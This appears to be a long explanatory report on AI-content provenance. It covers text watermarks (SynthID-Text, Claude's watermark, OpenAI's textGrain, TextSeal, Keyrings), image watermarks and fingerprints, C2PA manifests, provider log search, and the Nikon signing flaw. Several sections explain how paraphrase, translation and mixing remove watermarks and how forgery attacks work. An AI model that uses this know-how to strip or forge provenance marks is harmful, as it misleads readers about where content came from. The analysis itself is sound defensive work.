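Designers could make watermarks more robust by basing them on fewer preceding tokens, but short contexts recur often. Each time one recurs, the key favours the same next word, which makes the writing more repetitive. Sander and colleagues say contexts of at least three tokens rarely repeat.

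Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, used one fixed grouping of tokens throughout. Because this grouping does not depend on the preceding text, the edited passage in the example would keep 75% of its signal and have a z-score of 6.1. But the software would favour the same words everywhere, so someone with enough marked text might identify them by counting.

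A third option is to take the random numbers from a long secret sequence that doesn't depend on the text. The detector then searches for the best alignment between the sequence and the passage, so an inserted or deleted word shifts the match without breaking it. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). The search makes detection slower, which is a serious drawback for a company that expects to check a lot of text.

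### Claude's watermark

Anthropic has watermarked text from new Claude models since August 2026, using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, which now include many released before August. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

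Anthropic says light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but replacing every word will. Most editing falls between those two cases, and Anthropic has given no detection rates for it or for unedited text. The worked example suggests that a watermark in a short passage can become undetectable long before every word has changed. Anthropic lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation, mixing with other writing and very short passages among the reasons for a missed watermark.

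Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because access to the detector is limited. Anthropic currently offers it in a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. Google also restricts who can check text for SynthID, which Aaronson says has made it of little use to academics checking whether students are cheating. A newsroom or university with access to Claude's detector could run a useful test by editing a few hundred passages and publishing the results.

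### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default.

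textGrain partly steers each choice and leaves the rest to ordinary randomness. Xiang Li, its lead author and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the idea to Fan with a model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, both words still have a 50% chance, and even with one particular key the model can still write either.

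textGrain sets a budget for how much of the model's entropy the watermark may use up. In Li's example, the original choice contains 1 bit of entropy and the steered one 0.88 bits, so the watermark has used 12% of the model's freedom. The signal is weaker too. A method that let the key decide completely would match its preferred word every time, against 70% here, so this version would need about six times as many choices to reach the same z-score. OpenAI's real budget may be different, but any such system has to balance variety against detection.

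*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's results at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics and other content with less freedom in word choice. This limitation matters because OpenAI also applies the watermark to Codex, its coding tool.

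If the scores follow a bell curve, detection of the 200-token passages would fall from 80% to about 30% at a stricter false positive rate of one in 10,000.

The results after editing, which Fan gives for 400-token texts, are much worse.

| Words replaced by synonyms | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

This steep drop is probably a normal consequence of tying each choice to the tokens before it, not a flaw peculiar to textGrain. We can estimate the expected drop as in the worked example, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve and starting from 92% detection. If each choice depended on two preceding tokens, detection would fall to 65% and then 23%. If it depended on three, detection would fall to 55% and then 13%. OpenAI's figures of 66% and 17% are close to these estimates.

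OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it didn't publish figures for the comparison with its announcement. It plans to open-source the technology and add details to its technical report, which would let others check the claim.

The detector is available only to researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI has approved. It reports whether it found an OpenAI watermark and doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation. OpenAI said it kept the tool off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. Li gave Fan another reason, that open access would help people remove the watermark, as it would with image detectors. He expects textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and to do little against carefully rewritten text.

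### Rival methods from Meta and Mistral

Meta's TextSeal starts from Aaronson's method and restores variety by choosing at random between two secret keys for each token. The detector can't determine which key produced a given token, so it calculates scores under both. Sander and colleagues compared TextSeal with SynthID-Text on 400-token answers from an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. TextSeal detected more marked text at every level of variety they tested. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers.

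The watermark can also pass from one model to another. When Sander and colleagues trained a second model on TextSeal's marked output, they could detect traces of the watermark in that model. Meta proposes using this to detect when a competitor has trained a model on Meta's output without permission.

Mistral's Keyrings also uses several keys, but picks one hidden set of them for each request. With 256-token outputs and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, Mistral detected 91–95% of marked responses. The company reports better detection than with SynthID-Text, textGrain and Meta's newer TextSeal-2 when all the methods reduced the variety of answers by about the same amount.

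OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each report that their method equals or beats SynthID-Text. All three may be right, since they used different models, texts and measures of variety, but each company also chose its own test conditions. Mistral's test used the strictest limit on false positives, ten times stricter than OpenAI's. But its result is for unedited responses, and a signal that starts out stronger doesn't necessarily survive paraphrasing better.

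### Paraphrase and translation

Translating a watermarked English text into French replaces almost every token, so a detector that rebuilds its pseudorandom numbers from the French words will find no signal beyond chance. But if the translator is a watermarking model such as Claude, it chooses every word of the French version, which therefore carries a new Claude watermark even if a person wrote the English original.

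Back-translation, which takes a text into another language and back again, removes a watermark less thoroughly. Names, technical terms and common phrases often come back unchanged, and the watermark survives wherever a long enough run of the original tokens does. Paraphrasing leaves similar fragments. If those fragments made up half the text but were scattered at random, the z-score in the worked example would be 2.0 or 0.3, depending on the watermark's design. Real paraphrases tend to keep whole phrases, so somewhat more of the signal may remain.

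In an early test of green lists, the team that invented the method had GPT-3.5 and specialised paraphrasing models rewrite marked passages of 200 tokens. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.85, meaning that a rewritten marked passage scored higher than an unmarked one more than 85% of the time. However, AUC measures how well a detector ranks texts overall, not how well it works at a low false positive rate. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to detecting only about 20% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate.

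*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) found that paraphrasing, back-translation and pasting marked text into other writing all made SynthID-Text's watermark considerably harder to detect. Rijo reports that textGrain's signal mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. Aaronson, who has reason to defend watermarking, says its main technical drawback is that the mark is easy to remove, and that translating the text or paraphrasing it with an open model is enough.

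Removing a text watermark by paraphrasing takes less effort than removing an image watermark by regeneration. The person paraphrasing doesn't need to know the key or have access to the detector, and the result can be just as readable as the original. People also reword text without meaning to remove a watermark, for example when journalists rewrite press releases, students put notes into their own words or companies translate their websites.

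### Mixing with human writing

Adding human text leaves the marked words intact but makes the watermark harder to detect. If someone puts the 200-token marked passage into a 2,000-token essay, the z-score falls from 8.2 for the passage alone to about 2.6 for the whole essay. The passage still contributes 50 extra green tokens, but the detector now compares them with the random variation of a text ten times as long. A score of 2.6 barely passes the threshold for a 1% false positive rate and would fail a much stricter one.

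A detector can recover much of this by checking sections of the essay separately. Checking many sections makes a false alarm more likely, so each section needs a higher threshold. With 10,000 overlapping sections, a z-score threshold of about 4.8 would keep the false positive rate for the whole essay at or below 1%. The marked section still has a z-score of 8.2, well above that threshold.

TextSeal uses this kind of search, and Sander and colleagues report that it confidently detects marked text making up a tenth of a document, when detectors that score the whole document fail. Mixing is therefore easier to handle than paraphrasing, at least when the AI-written part is one continuous block. If a writer scatters single sentences from a chatbot through an essay, each section has too few marked words for the search to help much.

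Localised detection can also show a teacher which paragraph of an essay to ask the student about, whereas a single result for the whole essay might lead the teacher to treat all of it as AI-written. It still can't establish whether the model wrote that paragraph from scratch or heavily edited the student's draft.

### Watermarking meaning instead of words

Semantic watermarks are the main proposed defense against paraphrasing. They tie the signal to a text's meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps while changing the words.

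One version calculates its pseudorandom numbers from the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact tokens, so replacing "big" with "large" earlier in a sentence no longer disrupts the watermark in the words that follow. But the signal is still in individual words, and replacing those removes it. Alex Selby, a mathematician commenting on Aaronson's post, therefore calls such a method "only semi-semantic".

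A more ambitious version works on whole sentences. A separate model, called a semantic encoder, converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers act as coordinates, and the key determines which regions are acceptable. The software writes candidate sentences until one falls in an acceptable region. A paraphrase should fall close to the original, usually in the same region, so the detector can still count it.

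If the software accepts half of all possible meanings, it needs two attempts per sentence on average. In a ten-sentence passage, unmarked text would have acceptable meanings in nine or more sentences about 1.1% of the time, so a detector limited to 1% false positives would have to require all ten. If a paraphrase gave each sentence a 10% chance of moving to a random meaning, only about 60% of marked passages would still pass that test.

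If only a quarter of meanings are acceptable, seven matches are enough, with a false positive rate of about 0.35%. More than 99% of the paraphrased passages would reach that threshold. But the software would need four attempts per sentence, which again roughly doubles the computation needed for writing, and the restriction could exclude the best way to continue an argument. Merging or splitting sentences could cause further misses, which this calculation leaves out.

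Sander and colleagues accept that semantic watermarks are more robust, but didn't test them because the extra encoders make them harder to deploy. Aaronson says recent versions seem to work, although without theoretical guarantees, and expects them to make removal much harder. The 2025 assessment of SynthID-Text combined the watermark with a semantic method and reported better detection after the same kinds of editing. Li also suggests research on watermarks based on meaning and structure, but warns that considerable technical problems remain.

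False positives are one of those problems. With a word-level watermark, the developer can calculate how often chance alone would produce a high score. But people writing about the same subject express similar meanings, so with a semantic watermark their sentences may fall in the same regions, and unmarked articles on one topic could all score unusually high. Selby thinks a fully semantic method might still allow strict control of false positives, but would require more computation or slightly alter the writing. The general argument in *Watermarks in the Sand* also applies to text, so even a good semantic watermark would make removal harder but not impossible.

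### Is a fully rewritten text still AI-generated?

Anthropic argues that if someone replaces every word of a Claude text, it is "arguable" whether the result is still AI-generated. On this view, the watermark hasn't failed when it disappears, because it shows who chose the words, and a person has now chosen all of them. By the same standard, Claude's translation of a human essay carries a watermark because Claude chose the translation's words.

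The opposing view is that a text's ideas matter as well as its words. A student who rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's essay has still taken the argument, structure and choice of evidence from a machine. Many teachers would want to know that, and so might readers of a rewritten propaganda article. Li acknowledges that word-level watermarks can't account for this, because they rely only on the statistical relationship between words and a key, which doesn't show which ideas in a text matter.

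The right view depends on what the reader wants to know. A student who has rewritten every sentence has done much of the work that a language exam assesses, but may have done very little of the work in an essay meant to show original thought.

However, Anthropic's argument works only if a person does the rewriting. Paraphrasing tools and other language models can rewrite a text in seconds, and then a machine has chosen every word of both versions. The result is AI-generated by either standard, but a detector will find no watermark if the second model doesn't add one.

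## Does combining several signals make up for what each one loses?

Combining signals only partly makes up for what each one loses. The edits that destroy one signal often damage the others too, so a second signal recovers fewer copies than its own survival rate suggests. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a watermark and a fingerprint on the same altered images, each identified just over 60% of them, and together they identified 69%. Combining signals does more to increase the detail available to a checker, who can use a watermark that holds only a number to look up a full signed record.

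### Recovering a lost manifest

A soft binding relies on a second copy of the manifest, stored outside the file. C2PA's description of its lookup system implies these steps for a picture:

1. The software that makes the picture adds a watermark containing an identifier, and records the same identifier in the signed manifest.
2. It saves a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
3. A platform strips the manifest from the file, but the watermark stays in the pixels.
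4. A verifier, such as a web browser, reads the identifier and asks the repository for the matching manifest.
5. The verifier checks the manifest's signature and compares the manifest with the picture.

The last step guards against someone copying a watermark from one picture to another. The hard binding is no use for a recompressed copy. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a looser check, in which the manifest also contains a fingerprint of the original. The verifier computes the copy's fingerprint and accepts the manifest if

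‖φ_copy − φ_original‖ ≤ R,

where the left side is the distance between the two fingerprints and R is the largest distance allowed.

Publishing that fingerprint can reveal something about the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild small thumbnails from fingerprints alone. With one type of fingerprint, the thumbnails matched the right image among 5,000 in 1.7% of cases, about 85 times the rate expected by chance. *Soft Redaction* proposes replacing the fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that two fingerprints are close without revealing the stored one.

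Adobe already runs such a service. According to Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, a developer's software reads the identifier from a TrustMark watermark, sends it to Adobe with the picture, receives the IDs of matching manifests, and then fetches those manifests from Adobe's store.

Reading an unknown identifier is harder than confirming an expected one. Kazempourradi and colleagues compressed images marked with a weak setting of Meta's Pixel Seal. A detector given the expected 256-bit message confirmed it in every image, but only 32% of the images yielded all 256 bits correctly. In the same test, TrustMark's default version recovered its whole identifier from every image because it uses some of its bits for error correction. That leaves 61 bits for the identifier, enough for about two billion billion pictures. AudioSeal has only 16 bits, so a store with more than 65,536 recordings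 would have to reuse identifiers.

The lookup also catches false detections. TrustMark's decoder found a seemingly valid identifier in 2.7% of altered images that had never carried a watermark. If those identifiers were random, each would have about a 4 in 10 billion chance of matching an entry in a store of a billion manifests. A verifier should therefore ignore a TrustMark identifier that leads to no manifest.

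### Fingerprint lookup and near-matches

A fingerprint lookup works without a watermark. The registry stores a fingerprint of each published item, and the checker searches for the one closest to the copy's fingerprint. If the two are close enough, the registry returns that item's manifest.

Simple fingerprints such as Meta's PDQ summarise a picture's broad pattern of light and dark. Learned fingerprints come from neural networks and depend more on what the picture shows. With a limit of one false match per 10 million comparisons, PDQ identified 50% of the benchmark's altered images, a small version of DINOv2 (an open image model) identified 61%, and the best learned method identified 76%. Much of the difference comes from cropping. After a crop to 70% of the width and height, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while DINOv2 did so 91% of the time.

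The limit on false matches has to be strict because each search compares the copy with the whole registry. If a registry has N items and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, a search for an unregistered picture produces Np false matches on average. When p is one in 10 million, that average is about 0.01 for the benchmark's 99,000 images but 1 for a registry of 10 million. Keeping false matches to 1% of searches at that size would require p to be about one in a billion, which the benchmark had too few images to test.

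Near-copies caused even more trouble. The benchmark used product photos from online listings, where the same artwork might appear on cases for several phone models. When Kazempourradi and colleagues counted these variants as separate items, they had to set the threshold so strictly that every method identified less than a quarter of the altered images. Checking whether the two pictures' details lined up didn't solve this, because near-copies line up too. Memes that put different captions on one photo would presumably cause the same problem. A registry operator has to decide whether a match should mean "the same artwork" or "the exact item someone signed".

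Adding a watermark can also change a picture's fingerprint. With the ISCC Image-Code, an open fingerprinting standard, 62% of watermarked images no longer matched their unmarked originals. A company that uses both signals should therefore fingerprint the watermarked version it publishes.

Computing fingerprints is cheap, at about $1.29 per million images for PDQ, but Young and colleagues warn of significant costs at scale because they recommend that people review possible matches. Reviewers need thumbnails to look at, and these take far more storage than PDQ's 32 bytes per image.

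### Searching a provider's logs

For text, a provider can search its own log for output that resembles a suspect passage. This can work after paraphrasing has removed a watermark, because the log still contains the original wording.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether searching a log of AI-written text can identify paraphrased passages. They used two logs of 15 million passages each, paraphrased 2,000 passages with another model and searched for the originals. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search identified 97.3% of the paraphrases with a log of book-like text and 80.4% with a log of Wikipedia-like text. In a smaller test on long answers to questions, the heaviest paraphrasing cut detection of a green-list watermark to 56%, while log search still identified 98%.

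The best search method ranked passages by shared words and did better than one that compared meanings. Paraphrases evidently kept enough distinctive words to identify the source. Translation would replace most of those words, so this method would probably fail on a translated passage unless the provider translated it back first.

Log search is also less reliable on short passages. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and worked best on those of about 50 words or more. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a result in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced its accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the final texts kept the original meaning, so some of those misses may not be real failures.

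A popular provider's log would be far larger than the 15 million passages Krishna and colleagues tested, which they noted might be perhaps a week of output for a service answering millions of queries a day. As they enlarged the Wikipedia log from 1 million to 15 million passages, detection fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, or about 2.5 percentage points per doubling. If that continued, detection would be around 56% in a log a thousand times larger than their largest. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the published rates are too optimistic for a large provider today.

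Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop.

Privacy is a harder problem because the provider must keep everyone's conversations, and even a yes-or-no answer can reveal something about what they contain. For example, someone could submit a guess at the contents of a private letter and learn whether the chatbot had written anything similar. If the provider deletes old chats to protect users, it can no longer search them.

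Log search can also mislead when a person wrote the text and asked a chatbot only to correct the punctuation. The log then contains nearly the whole text as the model's output, so the search would find a strong match, although a watermark detector would probably find little sign of a watermark.

### How much does a second layer add?

Suppose a picture's metadata survives sharing 5% of the time and its watermark survives 90% of the time. If the two losses are independent, the chance that at least one signal survives is

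1 − (0.95 × 0.10) = 90.5%.

The metadata adds only half a percentage point because it is nearly always lost.

Even that is probably too high, because the losses are not independent. Copies that keep their metadata are mostly exact copies, which keep their watermarks too. If the whole 5% keep their watermarks, the combined rate stays at 90%. A screenshot always removes the metadata and also damages the watermark, so the watermark tends to fail on copies that have already lost their metadata.

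Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this overlap for watermarks and fingerprints. The table compares their results with what independent losses would give.

| Medium | Watermark alone | Fingerprint alone | Either, if independent | Either, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2) | 62% | 61% | 85% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 75% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC Video-Code) | 92% | 62% | 97% | 92% |

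For images, the fingerprint identified some copies with added borders or a slight tilt that the watermark missed, and the watermark identified some with added noise or text that the fingerprint missed. Both failed on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more and simulated screenshots. The two signals' failures were closest to independent for audio, though both failed when the speed or pitch changed. For video, the fingerprint added almost nothing to the watermark, but the watermark's test was easier because its detector only had to confirm an expected message.

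These percentages show that multiplying separate failure rates can badly overstate the benefit of a second layer. They are averages over a list of edits, many of them harsh, so they don't predict how many copies survive normal sharing.

A second signal can also add false alarms. If a watermark detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures and a fingerprint search wrongly matches 1%, a checker that accepts either result could raise false alarms on about 1.1%. Signed metadata adds almost none, because an unrelated file has almost no chance of matching the hash in a manifest.

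Signed metadata is therefore worth including even though it rarely survives. When it does, the checker learns who signed the file and which tools and edits they recorded, and can confirm that nobody has changed the file since. A 61-bit identifier alone can't provide any of this. The 5% in the example also doesn't count files whose metadata the platform could read at upload, before removing it.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

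In a study Microsoft published in February 2026, Young and colleagues compared how confident a checker can be in results from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, alone and together. They modelled a company that creates and signs media in a secure cloud service, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. The watermark and fingerprint are both linked to a stored copy of the manifest.

They then listed the results a checker could get after various errors and attacks. An attached manifest can match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five possible results each, including a match whose stored manifest has disappeared. Of the 60 combinations they listed, 20 give high confidence.

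| Confidence | Combinations | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | The attached manifest is valid and matches the file |
| High | 4 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file exactly |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the file has changed |
| Lowest | 18 | Only the fingerprint gives a usable match |
| None | 12 | Nothing leads to a usable record |

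The study counts possible combinations without estimating how common each one is, so the 20 combinations don't mean that a third of real files would get a high-confidence result. Sixteen of the 20 are variations on one case, in which an intact manifest determines the result whatever the other checks find.

The other four depend on recovering the manifest through the watermark, and they also require an exact hash match. This works for a file that has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a platform has also recompressed the picture, the checker can still recover the manifest, but the result drops to low confidence. Linking a watermark to a manifest does make high-confidence validation possible for "a broader volume" of media, as Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* says, but that volume probably excludes most copies on social platforms.

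Young and colleagues advise public tools to consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separating the weaker ones. A small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint, and someone can move a watermark to a picture where it doesn't belong. The public might trust these weaker results too much, and attackers could exploit that trust. Young and colleagues would still give them to forensic investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence.

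In one of C2PA's examples, a browser reads the watermark in a screenshot, recovers the manifest and reports to the viewer that AI made the picture. Google's public portal also reports watermark detections. Neither result would count as high confidence under Microsoft's scheme.

Microsoft's standard makes sense for a claim that a file is unaltered, but it seems too strict for a claim that AI helped make some version of a picture. A watermark that survives compression can be good evidence that AI was involved, if its false positive rate is low. A tool could report this and show the thumbnail from the recovered manifest next to the copy, so viewers could see what had changed.

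### Who keeps the stores and detectors running

Anyone with the file and a list of trusted certificates can check a manifest inside it, even if the manifest's maker has gone out of business. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) calls this verification "fully public". But recovering a lost manifest requires a working detector, a lookup service and a store of manifests.

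Creators can choose among several stores, so a verifier needs to know which one to search. C2PA describes a shared service that would direct each watermark query to the right store. The verifier also needs software that can read the watermark. By September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints, and a browser that supported only a few of them would miss pictures marked with the rest.

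If the store holding a picture's manifest closes, the watermark remains in the picture, but its identifier can no longer be used to retrieve the manifest. In Microsoft's scheme, the checker then has no usable result unless a fingerprint search finds a match, and even a match gives only the lowest confidence. A temporary outage has the same effect while it lasts. Keeping copies of the manifest in several stores would reduce the risk. Young and colleagues say that best practice for these stores still needs research, including whether to link them centrally.

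Fingerprint databases have a similar weakness. An operator replacing an outdated fingerprint method must compute new fingerprints from the original media, so it can't switch if it kept only the old fingerprints.

Lookups also give the store's operator information about the people checking. Adobe's procedure sends the picture itself, so a journalist verifying a sensitive image would reveal it to Adobe.

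Restricting a detector makes attacks harder but can prevent the public from recovering a manifest, even if the manifest store is open to everyone. TrustMark avoids this problem by publishing its decoder, which also helps attackers. For text, OpenAI and Anthropic decide who can use their watermark detectors, and each company alone can search its own logs. If either company withdrew access, an outside investigator would have no equivalent way to check a passage.

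## Can a signal survive and still mislead?

An intact signal can still mislead. It may describe the content wrongly because someone forged it, or because someone edited the content in a way that changed its meaning but left the signal readable. A signal can also be accurate but too coarse, as when a person's own essay carries the same watermark as one a chatbot invented. Researchers have shown in tests that forgery works, but there is little evidence on how often any of these problems occur outside tests.

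### Edits that change the meaning

Suppose a news agency watermarks its photos to show that they are genuine. The watermark has to survive cropping, so the detector can't depend on having the whole picture. If someone swaps one face in a crowd, most of the picture stays the same, and the detector will probably still find the watermark.

A hard binding would expose the swapped face, but it would also break when a messaging app compressed the untouched photo. The "fragile" watermarks that Young and colleagues describe have the same problem, because designers build them to fail after mild changes. Making a signal more or less sensitive can't solve this, because a harmful edit may change far fewer pixels than a harmless one.

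Robust watermarks are safer for flagging AI content than for certifying real photos. If a watermark survives a face swap, one that means "AI made this" is still broadly true, since AI made an earlier version, but one that means "this is a genuine photo" is now false.

Text watermarks can also survive an edit that reverses the text's meaning. In the worked example of a 200-token passage, replacing "safe" with "unsafe" would lower the z-score only from 8.2 to about 8.0, even if each green list depended on four preceding tokens. A detector would still attribute the passage to the model, even though the edit reversed the model's advice.

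One remedy is a watermark that also shows where someone has altered a picture. Liu and colleagues' key-based scheme does this by checking the starting noise region by region. In their tests, it detected up to 100% of tampered pictures and scored an altered spot higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to direct a reviewer's attention but not to map an edit precisely. The method works only on pictures generated with this watermark, so it can't protect the news agency's photos.

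### Forged watermarks

Forgery means putting a valid-looking signal on content it does not belong to. A forged "AI" watermark could discredit a real photo, and a forged "authentic" watermark could make a fake look trustworthy.

Earlier attacks averaged many marked pictures to expose the pattern they shared. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) tested this attack on Tree-Ring, a noise-based watermark. It succeeded every time, whether the attacker had five marked pictures or 5,000, though forgeries made from five looked poor. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that attackers often can't collect enough marked pictures. That may be true of a private photographer's watermark, but anyone can generate thousands of pictures with a public AI service.

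Newer attacks need only one leaked, marked picture. Zhu and colleagues tested one in which the attacker used a substitute image model and had neither the provider's model nor its secret key. For existing noise-based watermarks, the detector's AUC was nearly 1.0, so forged pictures almost always scored higher than ordinary unmarked ones. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), such a watermark is tied to the starting noise and not to what the picture shows. An attacker can therefore transfer it from a harmless picture to a very different one.

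Watermarks added after generation are also vulnerable to forgery. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on four open schemes, including Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Video Seal. The attacker has one watermarked picture and no access to the detector, the watermarking software or the unmarked original. They report that the attack can "effectively forge watermarks". Most of the team worked at Meta, so they had little reason to exaggerate Video Seal's weakness.

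None of these tests covered SynthID. Its private encoder makes some attacks harder, but an attack that needs only a marked picture doesn't require the encoder.

Making a watermark harder to forge can make it harder to detect after editing. Liu and colleagues point out that removal attacks lower a detector's score while forgery raises it, so moving the threshold to resist one makes the other easier. In the earlier 48-bit example, lowering the threshold from 41 matching bits to 33 lets the detector recognize many damaged watermarks, but a forger then has to match only 33 bits. Liu and colleagues' system uses the direction of the mismatch as well as its size, and reached up to 96.3% accuracy under forgery attacks.

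Another defence is to choose randomly among several secret keys for each picture. A forger who averages many pictures mixes their keys, and the detector rejects any picture that matches more than one key. In the Tree-Ring test, using four keys instead of one cut successful forgeries from 100% to 2%. This was a preliminary test of one attack, however. A forger who works from a single picture copies only one key, so the defence would presumably not stop the newer attacks.

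Designers can also tie the watermark to what the picture shows. In Zhu and colleagues' ISTS, for example, a watermark copied from a picture of a cat to a street scene should be in the wrong place. *SemBind* (2026) also ties watermarks to a picture's meaning. This approach probably helps less when the two pictures are alike, such as an AI image and a real photo of the same politician at a podium, because the detector has to treat similar pictures as equivalent for the watermark to survive ordinary editing.

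### Nikon's signed fakes

Forging a cryptographic signature is much harder than forging a watermark, so an attacker may instead try to get a genuine signature on a false picture. This happened to Nikon within days of its first camera with Content Credentials.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need their images to be highly trustworthy. A photographer, Adam Horshack, then found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) describes how Horshack's camera signed a picture taken with a second camera that didn't have C2PA. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen.

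Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, eight days after the launch, and suspended the service. It later told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. The credentials on their existing pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance", so honest photographers lost their credentials too.

These steps didn't stop the fakes from passing checks. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), cameras that already had certificates could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Common validation tools also didn't check by default whether an issuer had revoked a certificate. When Horshack turned that check on, the fake pictures failed validation.

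The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The list of changes in the camera's October 2026 update doesn't mention Content Credentials (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released*, 2026).

Other camera makers are trying to confirm that a signed picture shows a real scene. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution can check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen, but as of December 2026 it works only for still images. Horshack's AI picture never passed through the lens, so a depth check would catch that kind of fake only if the camera securely linked its depth measurements to the picture it signed.

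### The 2026 security analysis of C2PA

The Nikon case exposed weaknesses in one camera and in the wider system. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specification, several validators and the programme that certifies products. Their team included a researcher from the US National Security Agency.

C2PA says its hashes and signatures ensure that "any tampering of the asset provenance can be detected". Golaszewski and colleagues tested C2PA against five goals and found that it met none of them. They took two goals from the specification, detecting changes to the credentials and detecting changes to the protected parts of a file. They added reliable timestamps, agreement between validators and protection of the whole file.

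| Weakness | What the team demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Validators don't have to check for revoked certificates | Months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI image as valid |
| Validators can disagree | Another tool, Verifieddit, reported the same signature as invalid, but didn't mention the revocation |
| Someone can replace a timestamp | Validators displayed the altered date without a warning |
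| A signer can leave parts of a file unprotected | A validator displayed a false location that the team had inserted into a Google Pixel 10 Pro photo |
| Certificates expire | An unchanged picture from Arizona's election office was valid in January 2025 but failed a year later |

The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. An honest timestamp service certifies only the current time, so the most likely misuse is making an old picture look recently signed.

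C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Under the permitted method, a validator queries an outside service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloadable lists of revoked certificates because a validator can search a list privately, but C2PA forbids such lists. Mandatory checks would have caught the Nikon fakes after the revocation. Such checks wouldn't help while a flaw is still secret, and a forger who found a flaw would have less reason to report it than Horshack did.

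These findings show that particular attacks are possible, not that most manifests are wrong. Golaszewski and colleagues didn't break the underlying cryptography, and a valid manifest is still useful evidence when nobody has a strong motive to fake it. But they advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their demonstrations support that advice, since a wrong date or location can change what a news photo proves.

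C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. Certification is also a weak safeguard because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't include inspecting their code.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for deceptions that make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic, and some of these attacks require no forgery.

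Suppose a genuine photo shows police beating a protester. Someone who wants to discredit it could use an AI tool to erase a lamp post in the background. The tool would accurately record that AI had edited the picture, and might add a watermark. A checker that reported only "AI-generated or modified" would then make real evidence easier to dismiss.

Young and colleagues recommend showing the original thumbnail and the edited area so that viewers can see that only the lamp post changed. But those details are in the manifest, so sharing can remove what viewers need to correct the mistake and leave a watermark that shows only that AI was involved.

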